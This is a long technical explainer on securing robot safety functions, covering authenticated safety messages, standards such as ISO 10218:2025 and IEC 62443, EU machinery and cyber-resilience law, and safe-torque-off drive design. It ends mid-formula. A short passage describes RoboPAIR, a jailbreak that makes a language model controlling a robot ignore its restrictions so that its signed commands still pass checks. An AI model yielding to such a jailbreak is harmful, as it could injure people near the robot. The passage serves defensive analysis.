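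A designer can use a safety protocol and cryptography together by wrapping each safety message, with its own counter and checksum, in a cryptographic layer and treating that layer as part of the black channel. If the cryptographic software crashes or garbles a message, the safety software at the receiving end detects the loss or corruption and stops the machine, so those faults don't require the cryptographic software to have a SIL. But if the cryptographic layer accepts a forgery, the safety layer won't detect it. The watchdog is still necessary because an attacker can delay a genuine message without knowing any key.

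### The cost in delay and availability

Calculating a tag takes very little time. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) measured about 0.010 milliseconds for HMAC and 0.005 for a code based on AES, using messages from electricity substations. A drive that receives a new target every millisecond would spend about 1 per cent of each millisecond checking an HMAC, if its processor were as fast as the one in the test.

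The surrounding software adds more delay. ROS 2, a popular open-source framework for robot software, usually sends its messages through a communication system called DDS, which has optional security extensions (DDS Security). *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the mean delay over a million samples was 1.55 times as long with DDS Security as without it.

Another option is to send the messages through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between computers. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that ROS 2's security tools almost doubled the delay in some cases, and that a VPN could cut it by more than half in the best case. The software has changed since 2018, so a robot builder has to measure both options before choosing. These ratios are also of little use without the starting delay. A 55 per cent increase adds only 0.11 milliseconds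 to a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, which would affect few robots, but it adds 11 milliseconds to a delay of 20 milliseconds.

Protecting small messages adds the most overhead relative to their size, because part of the overhead is fixed. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found a notable increase in delay for 32-byte messages on a secured wired network. Protecting messages in batches reduced the overhead per message. Robot commands are also small; target positions for seven joints take 56 bytes at 8 bytes each. However, batching is a poor fit for them because the first command in a batch has to wait for the last.

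Some older equipment has no room in its messages for a tag. *Quantifying Control Performance Loss* proposes overwriting the last few bits of each sensor reading with part of an HMAC. The message stays the same length, but the controller receives random noise in place of those bits of precision. With an 8-bit tag, a forger would guess correctly once in 256 attempts on average, so the controller would have to judge a run of messages rather than trust any single one.

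Cryptography also creates new reasons for a robot to stop. A certificate, the signed file that links a device to its public key, may expire. A technician may replace a faulty joint and be unable to register the new one's key. In either case the receiver rejects genuine commands, the watchdog times out and production stops until someone renews the certificate or registers the key.

These costs help explain why many installations still lack authentication, a gap reported in ODVA's *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, a 2026 paper by four organisations that maintain industrial network standards. The organisations recommend switching on the security features of Ethernet-based protocols where a risk assessment shows they are needed, and isolating older networks behind secure gateways. They accept that a plant may disable some features to work with old devices if it has enough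 other protection. Every installation they describe also depends on locked doors and cabinets, because they don't consider it feasible for a protocol to withstand a direct physical attack.

### Wireless controls

A wired pendant's cable connects it to one robot, and pulling the cable out opens the stop circuit. IEC 62745, the standard for cableless control of machinery, addresses both points for radio handsets. The receiver must respond only to the handset assigned to it, which manufacturers arrange by *pairing* the two devices. The machine must also stop automatically when the receiver has had no valid signal for a set time, and it must not restart just because the signal returns.

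If the time limit is too short, a person walking between the handset and the receiver can stop the robot, but if it is too long, the robot keeps moving after the operator has lost control. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers half a metre before it begins to stop.

Pairing prevents mix-ups, but it keeps out impostors only if it also gives the two devices a secret key. Otherwise an attacker can pose as the handset by transmitting its address. Cryptography can't prevent jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the signal with noise. The automatic stop makes jamming fairly harmless for an arm bolted to the floor, although the work still halts.

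Legged robots are more vulnerable to delay. In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) writes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on a staircase and fall, but also gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for handheld controllers. Both can be true if the robot balances using its own computers and only takes directions from the operator. The delay becomes dangerous when balancing depends on the link, or when losing the link cuts power to the legs.

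### What security researchers found

The best-known studies of industrial equipment date from 2017 and 2019. In the first, researchers from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro found flaws in an ABB robot controller that could let an attacker on the network change how the robot moved. ABB responded with software fixes. In the second, Trend Micro examined radio remote controls for cranes and other machines from seven manufacturers. It found products that accepted recorded or forged commands because they relied on undisclosed protocols rather than sound cryptography. Some of the manufacturers issued new firmware.

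Recent work has concentrated on robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, which many laboratories can afford. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) examined the Go2, a four-legged robot that its owner connects to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth with a phone app. The Bluetooth link encrypts its opening message with a key written into the software. Anyone who takes the software apart can find the key, so the encryption doesn't show that the person setting up the robot owns it.

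*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a more serious flaw in the same set-up process on Unitree's G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 quadrupeds. The robot fails to check some of the text it receives, so an attacker can run programs on it and gain lasting access. In September 2025 the flaw was still present across firmware versions. Sabouri adds that such an attack could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth. An attacker who can run programs on the robot doesn't need to forge commands, because the robot's own software can send them.

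*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) nevertheless gives the G1 an overall grade of B+. The researchers found two layers of encryption on the robot. They recovered the fixed key to one but failed in more than 500 attempts to break the other, which is tied to the robot's hardware. The grade seems generous given the Bluetooth flaw, because strong encryption of the robot's internal data does little good if a stranger can get in through the set-up link.

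Sabouri reports that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own cryptographic keys, while Unitree's robots have had weaknesses in credentials shared across a fleet. The comparison relies on public documents and disclosed flaws, so it may partly reflect how much attention each manufacturer has attracted. Few researchers work on the subject. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

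### Genuine commands that do harm

If the private key is well protected, a valid signature identifies the device that sent a command. Like a lease or a control token, the signature is not evidence that the command is wise.

When a trained model chooses a robot's commands, an attacker may not need a key. Sabouri lists RoboPAIR among the few security studies carried out directly on four-legged robots. RoboPAIR is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its restrictions. If an attacker uses a jailbreak on a model that controls a robot through an authorised computer, the computer still signs whatever the model chooses. The robot checks the signature and the counter, finds both correct, and moves.

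## Security duties in safety standards and law

Safety rules for machines long covered worn parts, design mistakes and careless users, but not attackers. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires control systems to withstand operating stresses and external influences, but doesn't mention malice. That made sense when a robot was connected only to its own pendant. When a robot is on a network, an attacker who raises its arm's speed limit can injure a nearby technician, just as a failed transistor can.

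Safety engineers still disagree about whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity at all, a question that an ISO 10218 committee member called controversial in ELE Times. One argument for keeping the two separate is that attack methods change much faster than safety standards. ISO 10218, the robot standard, had no new edition between 2011 and 2025. An argument for combining them is that a security specialist may not know which of a robot's settings keep a technician alive. The current rules are a compromise in which safety standards and law require manufacturers to protect the safety functions, and separate security standards supply most of the methods.

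### What ISO 10218 requires

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to ELE Times. ANSI says the new requirements apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. They therefore cover tampering with a speed limit but not stealing a production recipe.

The standard leaves most of the decisions to the designer. It refers to IEC TS 63074, a technical specification on security for machine safety systems, which relies on the IEC 62443 series. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 and calls the standard's cybersecurity information limited. Neither account mentions a default security level to match the default performance levels. Two integrators could therefore assess the same cell and choose very different protection if one assumes the attacker is a bored employee and the other assumes a criminal gang.

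A planned technical report, ISO/TR 20218-3, will give more guidance. Technical reports can explain requirements but can't add any. The committee member expects it to expand on cybersecurity, while IBF Solutions describes it as a practical explanation of the new edition's technical changes. IBF Solutions expected it to be published at the end of 2025, but in September 2026 its article still called the report a future document.

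### From an attack to a lost safety function

IEC TS 63074 deals with attacks that could stop a safety-related control system from keeping a machine safe. The designer starts from the safety functions in the risk assessment and works back to the ways someone could interfere with them. Take the reduced-speed function, with its limit of 250 millimetres per second:

1. An attacker obtains a contractor's password.
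2. The robot's remote-maintenance link accepts that password from anywhere, and the safety controller accepts new settings without a second check.
3. The attacker changes the limit to 1,500 millimetres per second. The safety function keeps running and its self-tests pass, but it now enforces the wrong number.
4. A fault or a forged command makes the arm swing towards a nearby technician at six times the expected speed, with 36 times the kinetic energy.

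The draft standard *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption* (2025) from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, starts from the principle that vulnerabilities can't create new hazards. The arm in the example could always hit someone, and the attack removes the protection against that.

If an attacker forges a motion command but leaves the reduced-speed function intact, that function still limits the arm's speed. But if the forged command opens the gripper while it holds a heavy part over someone's foot, the speed limit doesn't help. The designer therefore needs to consider the worst command an attacker could get the controller to carry out. If a safety function would contain the result, protecting that function may be enough; otherwise, ordinary commands also need protection for safety reasons.

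IEC 62443 supplies the countermeasures. A designer groups equipment with similar needs into *zones*, controls the connections between them, and gives each zone a target *security level*:

- **Level 1** protects against casual or accidental misuse, such as a technician connecting to the wrong robot.
- **Level 2** protects against deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills.
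- **Level 3** protects against sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial control systems and have moderate resources.
- **Level 4** protects against similar attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation.

In the example, the designer could put the safety controller in a zone with no direct route from the internet and require someone to turn a key switch at the cell before the controller accepts new settings, so a stolen password alone would not be enough to change them.

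### Why a security level is not a SIL

Engineers can add the failure rates behind a SIL because parts fail at random and, apart from common causes, independently of one another. A security level describes the skill and resources of the attacker that a system should resist, so it has no failure rate to add.

Past operation is a poor basis for estimating the hourly rate of successful attacks. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots that have run around the clock for ten years, or 87.6 million robot-hours, without a successful attack. A common statistical rule puts the upper limit of the rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at 3 divided by the number of hours. That gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would fall within PL e. If somebody then published a way to take over that model, an attacker could control every robot within reach the same day. The ten years without a successful attack showed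 only that nobody had yet found the flaw or used it.

Unlike a worn relay, attackers also adapt to the defence and look for another route if a manufacturer closes one. A second safety channel may not stop them, because one flaw can give access to both if the channels run the same firmware.

Security levels can't be added together because they are ranks, so two zones at level 2 don't make a system at level 4. They are also unrelated to SIL numbers, since a well-protected controller may have poor hardware.

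Some attack rates are still worth estimating. Untargeted malware hits many companies, and insurers can count the claims. These figures help a company set its budget, but they are little help in predicting the next flaw in a particular robot.

CENELEC takes the same view in its draft, judging the risk by the effect on functional safety because it considers the probability of malicious use unpredictable. However, IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes a step that estimates the likelihood of a successful attack from the machine's exposure, the attacker's abilities and the time available. The two descriptions are consistent if the estimate measures how hard an attack would be, not how often people will attempt one. This step gives each safety function a *safety-related security level* (SRSL), from 0 for completely isolated networks to 3 for the most serious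 threats. The designer then has to meet both the SRSL and the performance level for each function.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Directive. One of its safety requirements, section 1.1.9 of Annex III, is called "protection against corruption". It has four main parts:

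- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to such software needs protection too.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
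- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

Section 1.2.1 covers the reliability of control systems. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, they must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. Authorities may request the log to check conformity. Another requirement makes single point of control legally binding, since using one control position must block all the others except for their stop controls.

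The Regulation sets out results but leaves the methods open, and it doesn't mention passwords, message authentication codes or signatures. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leaves room for argument, although a manufacturer would find it hard to call an attack unforeseeable after researchers had published it. The duty on connected devices matters for learned policies because the computer that runs one may be such a device. That duty covers any connection that leads to a hazardous situation, whether or not the device had permission to connect.

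The new rules apply to each robot a manufacturer places on the market from 20 January 2027, even if the model is old. A robot already placed on the market under the Directive stays legal to resell. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This exemption may cover some experimental robots, but it doesn't cover a standard arm that a laboratory buys.

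### The supporting standard, EN 50742

CENELEC is writing EN 50742 to turn these requirements into engineering tasks. The standard covers only section 1.1.9 and the parts of section 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and logs. According to IBF Solutions, the final draft was out for its last vote on 5 October 2026. A manufacturer can't yet rely on it for a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must first list the finished standard in the Official Journal.

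The standard offers two routes. A machine builder with no experience of IEC 62443 can follow the standard's own process and product requirements (Approach A). A manufacturer that already works to IEC 62443 can instead use the development process, system requirements and component requirements from IEC 62443 (Approach B). The draft's worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, because threats to the same safety function can be very different behind a factory fence and on a public street.

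According to IBF Solutions, the machine should switch off network services it doesn't need, verify that commands come from an authorised source, and start only software signed by the manufacturer. If it detects a loss of integrity in the safety control system, it must go to a safe state. IBF Solutions also lists checksums as a way to detect manipulated messages, but a plain CRC does not protect against deliberate forgery.

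People other than the manufacturer must also be able to use the log. If it uses a binary format, the documentation must describe the format well enough for a third party to write a converter. Where electronic records aren't practical, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace them.

The draft has two large gaps. It covers a machine's interfaces to external systems but not those systems themselves, so it excludes fleet servers. CENELEC also states that the draft doesn't address the role of the user. A factory can undo much of the manufacturer's security work by exposing its remote-maintenance password.

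### The September 2026 listing of EN ISO 10218

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025 under the old Directive on 7 September. It also repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, so the presumption of conformity covers new robots for about four and a half months.

The decision doesn't carry the listing over to the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission lists the standard again, manufacturers may keep using EN ISO 10218 after that date but will have to show that their products meet the Regulation's requirements. The committee member in ELE Times wasn't sure whether the standard already needs an update for this purpose. IBF Solutions expects the Commission to list two other machinery standards under the Regulation with restrictions that exclude parts of them from the presumption of conformity. The Commission could restrict EN ISO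 10218 in the same way.

The Directive has no rules on corruption, so even a complete listing under it couldn't show that a robot meets the new corruption rules. This is why EN 50742 matters to robot manufacturers.

### What the 2026 omnibus laws changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amends the Machinery Regulation along with the AI Act. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the changes. They keep the January 2027 date and both security requirements, but remove machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Because the AI Act's requirements include cybersecurity, manufacturers of robots with high-risk AI can expect further security duties by then.

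A second package, the subject of the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), could affect the Regulation. It includes a proposal on digital documents and *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself. Manufacturers could use these specifications where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* (2026). That could help if EN 50742 or a new listing of EN ISO 10218 came late. The deal of June 2026 still needed formal approval from the Council and the Parliament.

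### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers almost all products with software and a data connection, including robots and their pendants. A robot can also fall under the Machinery Regulation, which protects people from injury. The Act's protection extends to data and the networks a product connects to. Neither the AI omnibus nor the Omnibus IV proposal lists the Act among the laws it amends.

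As adopted in 2024, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products sold before the Act applies in full, so they can apply to a robot from 2020.

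From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for a support period based on how long the product is likely to be used. The minimum is five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. IBF Solutions notes that machines often last 20 years or more, so five years of support would leave many robots unsupported for most of their lives.

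Standards for the Act are still in progress. The Cypriot standards body CYS lists final votes dated 9 October 2026 on two parts of EN 40000, which cover vocabulary and general principles for the cybersecurity of such products.

### The United States

ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025) describes the American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, as a national adoption that includes both parts of ISO 10218:2025 in full. The American standard therefore has the same cybersecurity requirements and leaves the same decisions open. ANSI's catalogue marks this entry as historical without giving a reason, so a buyer should check which edition is current.

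The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025) reports that the industry association A3 published the standard in September 2025 and planned a third part for companies that use robot cells. That part could cover some of what EN 50742 leaves out, such as who may hold passwords and who installs updates.

R15.06 is voluntary in the United States, which has no federal law like the Machinery Regulation that sets requirements robots must meet before sale. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specific to robots. It can act against an employer under the general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and may use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised. An American manufacturer that sells to Europe must still meet the European rules.

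### Patching a validated machine

Security updates are most useful when companies install them quickly. But a safety function has a validated configuration, meaning the exact hardware, software and settings that engineers tested. The functional-safety standards require engineers to analyse any later change to the safety software and repeat the affected tests. Until this is done, a factory may have to choose between running with a known vulnerability and relying on a safety function that nobody has tested in its new form.

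Suppose a safety PLC takes 40 milliseconds to react to a light curtain, and a patch adds 20 milliseconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person gets 32 millimetres closer to the arm in those extra 20 milliseconds. If the light curtain stands at exactly the minimum distance, it is now too close, and the cell no longer meets its safety requirements even though the patch works as intended and the PLC has no fault.

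Standards bodies, legislators and manufacturers offer several partial answers:

- **Separate the software.** A designer can put network services and certificates on a separate processor or gateway, so most patches don't touch the safety software. The Cyber Resilience Act supports this by requiring manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from new features. Separation doesn't help if the flaw is in the safety software itself.
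- **Test before installing.** IEC TR 62443-2-3, a report on patch management, divides the work. Suppliers test patches and tell customers which ones suit their products, and the plant keeps an inventory, tries the patch on spare equipment where it can, and installs it during a planned stop.
- **Block the attack in the meantime.** The plant can disconnect remote maintenance or close a network port within minutes. This leaves the validated configuration unchanged, but a robot that depends on the connection may have to stop work.
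- **Show what has changed.** Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, displays a short code calculated from the arm's safety settings, and Siemens calculates a signature for a PLC's safety program. If the value is the same after an update, the technician knows that those settings or that program survived it. The value doesn't show whether new firmware reacts as fast as the old.
- **Plan for updates from the start.** According to IBF Solutions, EN 50742 requires that functional safety hold both during and after an update. In practice the robot should be in its safe state while the update runs, and restart only after a deliberate command.

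Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a person who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Installing a patch that the manufacturer planned and issued therefore doesn't transfer the manufacturer's duties to the plant, though installing one that the plant wrote itself might.

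The Cyber Resilience Act generally expects automatic security updates, but its recitals make an exception for industrial environments where these could interfere with operations. The manufacturer must still supply fixes promptly, and the plant decides when to install them.

How soon a plant installs a security patch should depend on how an attacker could reach the safety function. If the only route is through a locked cabinet, the patch can usually wait for the next planned stop. If the route is over the internet, the plant should close it the same day and then test the patch. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the safety software over a connection that the plant can't close, the robot should stay switched off until someone has installed and tested the fix.

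## Cutting and limiting power to the motors

Leases, signatures and passwords all deal with messages. The drive supplies the current a motor needs to move a robot's joint, so it is the last place where anything can overrule a command. Drives therefore have their own safety functions, which the standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines. Safe torque off (STO) removes all of the motor's torque. Most of the others leave the motor powered and monitor how it moves.

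### How safe torque off works

A servo drive feeds its motor through six power transistors, two for each of the three phases. To keep the motor turning, the drive has to switch them on and off in a precise sequence, thousands of times a second. If all six stay off, the drive can't produce torque. Safe torque off (STO) keeps them off without involving the software that calculates the sequence, so it still works if that software has crashed or is carrying out a forged command.

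Texas Instruments' *TÜV SÜD-assessed safe torque off (STO) reference design for industrial drives* shows one way to build this. Each transistor has a gate driver, a small circuit that turns a weak signal from the processor into the voltage that switches the transistor on. The driver works only when it has both of its power supplies, one on the processor's side and one on the transistor's side. The design has two STO inputs, and each controls an electronic switch in one of these supplies. When an input loses its signal, its switch opens and all six gate drivers lose that supply, so either input can stop the motor on its own. Engineers call this a *hardware fault tolerance* (HFT) of 1, meaning the function still works after any single fault.

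The inputs need 24 volts to keep the motor running, so a cut cable or a failed power supply also stops it. The voltage usually comes from a safety PLC. A Texas Instruments engineer explained in *TIDA-01599*, a thread on the company's support forum, that the inputs need electrical isolation because the PLC and the drive's logic have different power supplies.

A switch that has stuck closed causes no symptoms while the motor is running, so the equipment has to test itself:

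- **Test pulses.** A safety PLC briefly switches its outputs off to check that it still can. According to Texas Instruments (2017), filters in the drive should reject pulses shorter than 1 millisecond, so the tests don't stop the motor. The price is a slightly slower response to a real stop signal.
- **Diagnostics.** A separate processor checks both channels. It needs only SIL 1, although the STO function can reach SIL 3, because it plays no part in cutting the torque. If it fails, both switches still work, but the drive can no longer detect a fault in them.
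- **Feedback.** The block diagram in Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design for Industrial Drives* (2017) includes an output that reports whether the drive is in its safe state. The PLC can compare this with what it asked for.

According to Electronic Specifier's *Reference design implements safe torque off functionality*, an earlier version of the design could also block torque with a hardware signal that ended the switching sequence inside the drive's microcontroller. Because the microcontroller generates that sequence, a fault in it could defeat this method, whereas removing the gate drivers' power works regardless of what the microcontroller does.

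The testing company TÜV SÜD found the design "generally suitable" for SIL 3 and for PL e with category 3. Texas Instruments (2022) calls the design a concept implementation. Drive manufacturers can copy it, but they still need an assessment of the finished product, including the diagnostics processor, which the reference design leaves out.

### What can still happen after safe torque off

Electronic Design's *Achieving functional safety compliance for motor control systems* describes STO as an uncontrolled stop that also helps prevent an unexpected start-up. "Uncontrolled" means the drive no longer brakes the motor. A moving arm coasts, a raised arm can sink under its own weight, and a person can push a joint out of position. A pneumatic gripper may still open or close, because its air supply does not depend on the motor drive.

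A holding brake keeps gravity from moving the joint, and IEC 61800-5-2 defines a function for controlling it called *safe brake control*. Electronic Specifier's *Smart brake control reference design for servo drives* describes a version with two output channels. The brake releases when its coil receives voltage and engages when the supply is cut, so it also holds the joint during a power failure. Neither function makes the wiring safe to touch, because the drive may still contain dangerous voltages. An electrician has to disconnect the drive from the mains before opening it.

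STO doesn't prevent a small jerk either. If two particular transistors short-circuit at once, current can flow through the motor without any signal from the gate drivers. A permanent-magnet motor may then turn up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. With four pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, that is 45 degrees at the motor and 0.45 degrees at the joint, or about 8 millimetres at the end of a one-metre arm. This hardly matters in open space, but it could matter if someone's finger is between the gripper and a fixture.

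### Functions that check the motion

Since 2023, ISO 13849-1 has required a detailed specification for each safety function. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, the specification must include the triggering event, the required reaction and performance level. The table sets out the main drive functions in a similar way. For the last four functions, the usual reaction to a violation is a safe stop or STO.

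| Function | What it measures | What triggers the reaction | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Nothing about the motion | Loss of either input signal | Coasting, sinking, movement by outside forces |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Braking time, or speed during braking | A stop request starts the braking; the end of the allowed time or a failure to slow down leads to STO | Movement while braking, then the same as for STO |
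| Safe operating stop (SOS), the last stage of safe stop 2 (SS2) | Position | The motor leaves a small window around its resting position | Holding a load, pushing against an obstacle, tiny movements |
| Safely-limited speed (SLS) | Speed | Speed above the limit | Any movement below the limit |
| Safely-limited position (SLP) | Position | Movement beyond the permitted range | Any movement inside the range, at any speed |
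| Safe direction (SDI) | Direction of movement | Movement the wrong way, beyond a small tolerance | Any speed in the permitted direction |

The ABB manual *Safety application examples* gives an example of SS1. Pressing the emergency stop or breaking a light curtain's beam makes the drive brake, and the safety program checks that it stops within a preset time.

When a drive is faulty, checking the slowdown itself can trigger STO much sooner than checking only the time. Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second when the stop request arrives, and a fault makes it accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. With a fixed time of 0.5 seconds, the arm travels 1.1 metres and reaches 3.5 metres per second before STO acts. If the drive checks the slowdown and detects the problem after 50 milliseconds, the arm has travelled less than 6 centimetres and is moving at 1.25 metres per second. In both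 cases, the arm must then coast or brake to rest.

ISO 10218 has a robot-level equivalent of the last stage of SS2, called *monitored standstill*. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025) gives the example of a cell where an operator feeds in parts by hand. The arm may stand still beside the operator with its motors on, as long as it stays within the window. But it can still push back hard if something presses against it.

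The ordinary controller is supposed to keep the arm within the limits on speed, position and direction. If it doesn't, the safety function stops the arm rather than correcting the command. The arm always overshoots the limit before it stops. If a fault accelerates an arm at 5 metres per second squared from a limit of 250 millimetres per second, and detection takes 20 milliseconds, the arm reaches 350 millimetres per second before it begins to stop. The integrator also has to allow for the stopping distance when setting a position limit, so the limit is set short of the wall or walkway that the arm must not reach.

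### From motors to the whole arm

A drive measures one motor, but people get hit by the gripper or the elbow. The speed of a point on the arm depends on its distance from the joint and the joint's speed. A base joint turning at 0.25 radians per second (about 14 degrees per second) moves a gripper one metre away at 250 millimetres per second, and a second joint turning at the same time can add to that. To enforce a speed limit at the gripper, a safety-rated controller has to combine the readings from all the joints. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the control manufacturer's safety specialists, describes this kind of monitoring, which covers speeds, positions and orientations in space, as one of the company's core skills.

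The calculation needs the right tool dimensions. If a technician fits a gripper 300 millimetres long and leaves the tool length at zero, a wrist turning at 2 radians per second moves the fingertips at 600 millimetres per second. The safety controller calculates a fingertip speed of zero, because a tool length of zero places the fingertips at the wrist. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has separate clauses on setting the tool's reference point and on setting the parameters of safety functions.

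ISO also lists four ways to limit where a robot can go: mechanical, electromechanical, software-based and dynamic. A steel end stop bolted to the joint works even if every sensor has failed, but someone has to go to the robot with a spanner to change it. Software limits can follow the shape of the cell, and dynamic limits can change during the work, for example when a person approaches one side. This flexibility may also let an attacker change them without visiting the cell.

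Two other functions in the standard limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance. They matter because braking distance grows with the square of speed. An arm that slows at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second and 40 centimetres from 2 metres per second. If the cell has only 10 centimetres of room for the arm to stop, the arm can move at no more than 1 metre per second, and the limit is lower once reaction time is included.

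### A required level for each function

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set one requirement for the safety functions of an industrial robot, which Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) gives as PL d with category 3, or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1. Both options usually meant two channels, though the channels didn't need to be in separate boxes. One layout in the paper puts one safety channel in the robot's main processor and the other in its communication processor.

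The 2025 edition replaced this rule with Annex C of Part 2, which sets a default level for each function and marks each as mandatory, conditional or optional. For example, the emergency stop is mandatory, while the enabling function is conditional, with a default of PL d. Taczała also lists monitored standstill as conditional. IBF Solutions adds that the standard now requires a safety function for the normal stop, for example at the end of a shift. The robot must come to rest without dropping its load, and having a proper normal stop should discourage people from using the emergency stop to switch the robot off.

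Annex C is normative in both parts, so its levels are requirements, though IBF Solutions wrongly calls it informative. The contents pages of Part 1 list "Annex C (normative) Safety functions". For Part 2, ISO (2025) lists "Annex C (normative) Safety function performance requirements", and the contents list from DIN, ISO's German member, agrees. Some neighbouring annexes are informative, including Annex D in both parts and the worked example for determining a level in Annex E of Part 2, which may explain the mistake.

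A normative annex is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The European edition of Part 1 also lists Annex C among the provisions that cover the Machinery Directive's requirement for safe and reliable control systems. The rules allow a designer to depart from a default level, but the annex is still binding.

### Why two channels are no longer compulsory

The new edition also relaxed the rule on structure. According to Analog Devices, a chip manufacturer, category 3 or a hardware fault tolerance of 1 is no longer mandatory if the failure rate is low enough. KEBA gives the requirements as SIL 2 and a PFHD below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its interview predates the final text, but Taczała gives the same PFHD limit for the published standard. That limit equals one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous operation, compared with 114 years at the highest failure rate PL d allows.

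The committee member in ELE Times says the new threshold came out of years of debate. A single channel with self-tests can meet it if the channel has a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and the tests detect 90 per cent of dangerous failures. The old rule accepted two channels whose tests detected only 60 per cent. Such a design needs a mean time of at least 43 years to meet the new threshold, so some robots that satisfied the old rule would miss it.

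The committee member defends the change by arguing that in complex electronics, design mistakes are a bigger concern than random faults, and a second channel with the same mistake doesn't help. Modern semiconductors can also be far more reliable than older mechanical parts and can test themselves more often. These are good reasons, but a second channel still works if the manufacturer's failure data are wrong by a factor of ten, an advantage the PFHD doesn't show. A single channel gives no protection between its failure and the next self-test. KEBA's specialists asked whether single-channel safety would now come to robotics, and whether other industries would follow.

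Small, weak robots have less strict safety requirements. *Class I* covers robots with a mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second, and IBF Solutions says their safety functions usually need only PL b. At those limits, the whole robot has a kinetic energy of about 0.3 joules, roughly that of a 300-gram tin dropped from 10 centimetres. The classification doesn't account for the robot's job, so an integrator who fits a scalpel has to assess the risk it adds. All other industrial robots are in Class II, and KEBA says a safety-rated function must monitor their speed whenever a person drives them in the reduced-speed manual mode.

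### Adding up the Siemens emergency stop

A level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor to the part that removes power. The Siemens emergency stop described by Ding and colleagues ends in two contactors, but the method would be the same with STO. Its evaluation stage consists of the safety PLC's processor and communication, at 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its input module, at 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, and its output module, at 2.00 × 10⁻⁹. The first column below gives the original chain, and the other two change one part of it. The columns are in units of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

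| Part of the chain | Original | With a rated radio link | With an unrated computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Evaluation (safety PLC) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Radio link | – | 10.00 | – |
| Reaction | 1.45 | 1.45 | unknown |
| **Total** | **about 7.35** | **about 17.35** | **none** |

The original total, which meets PL e, holds only under the assumptions behind it, and two of these are easy to overlook.

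The first is how often the contactors switch, because they wear a little each time. Their mean time to dangerous failure is

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n)

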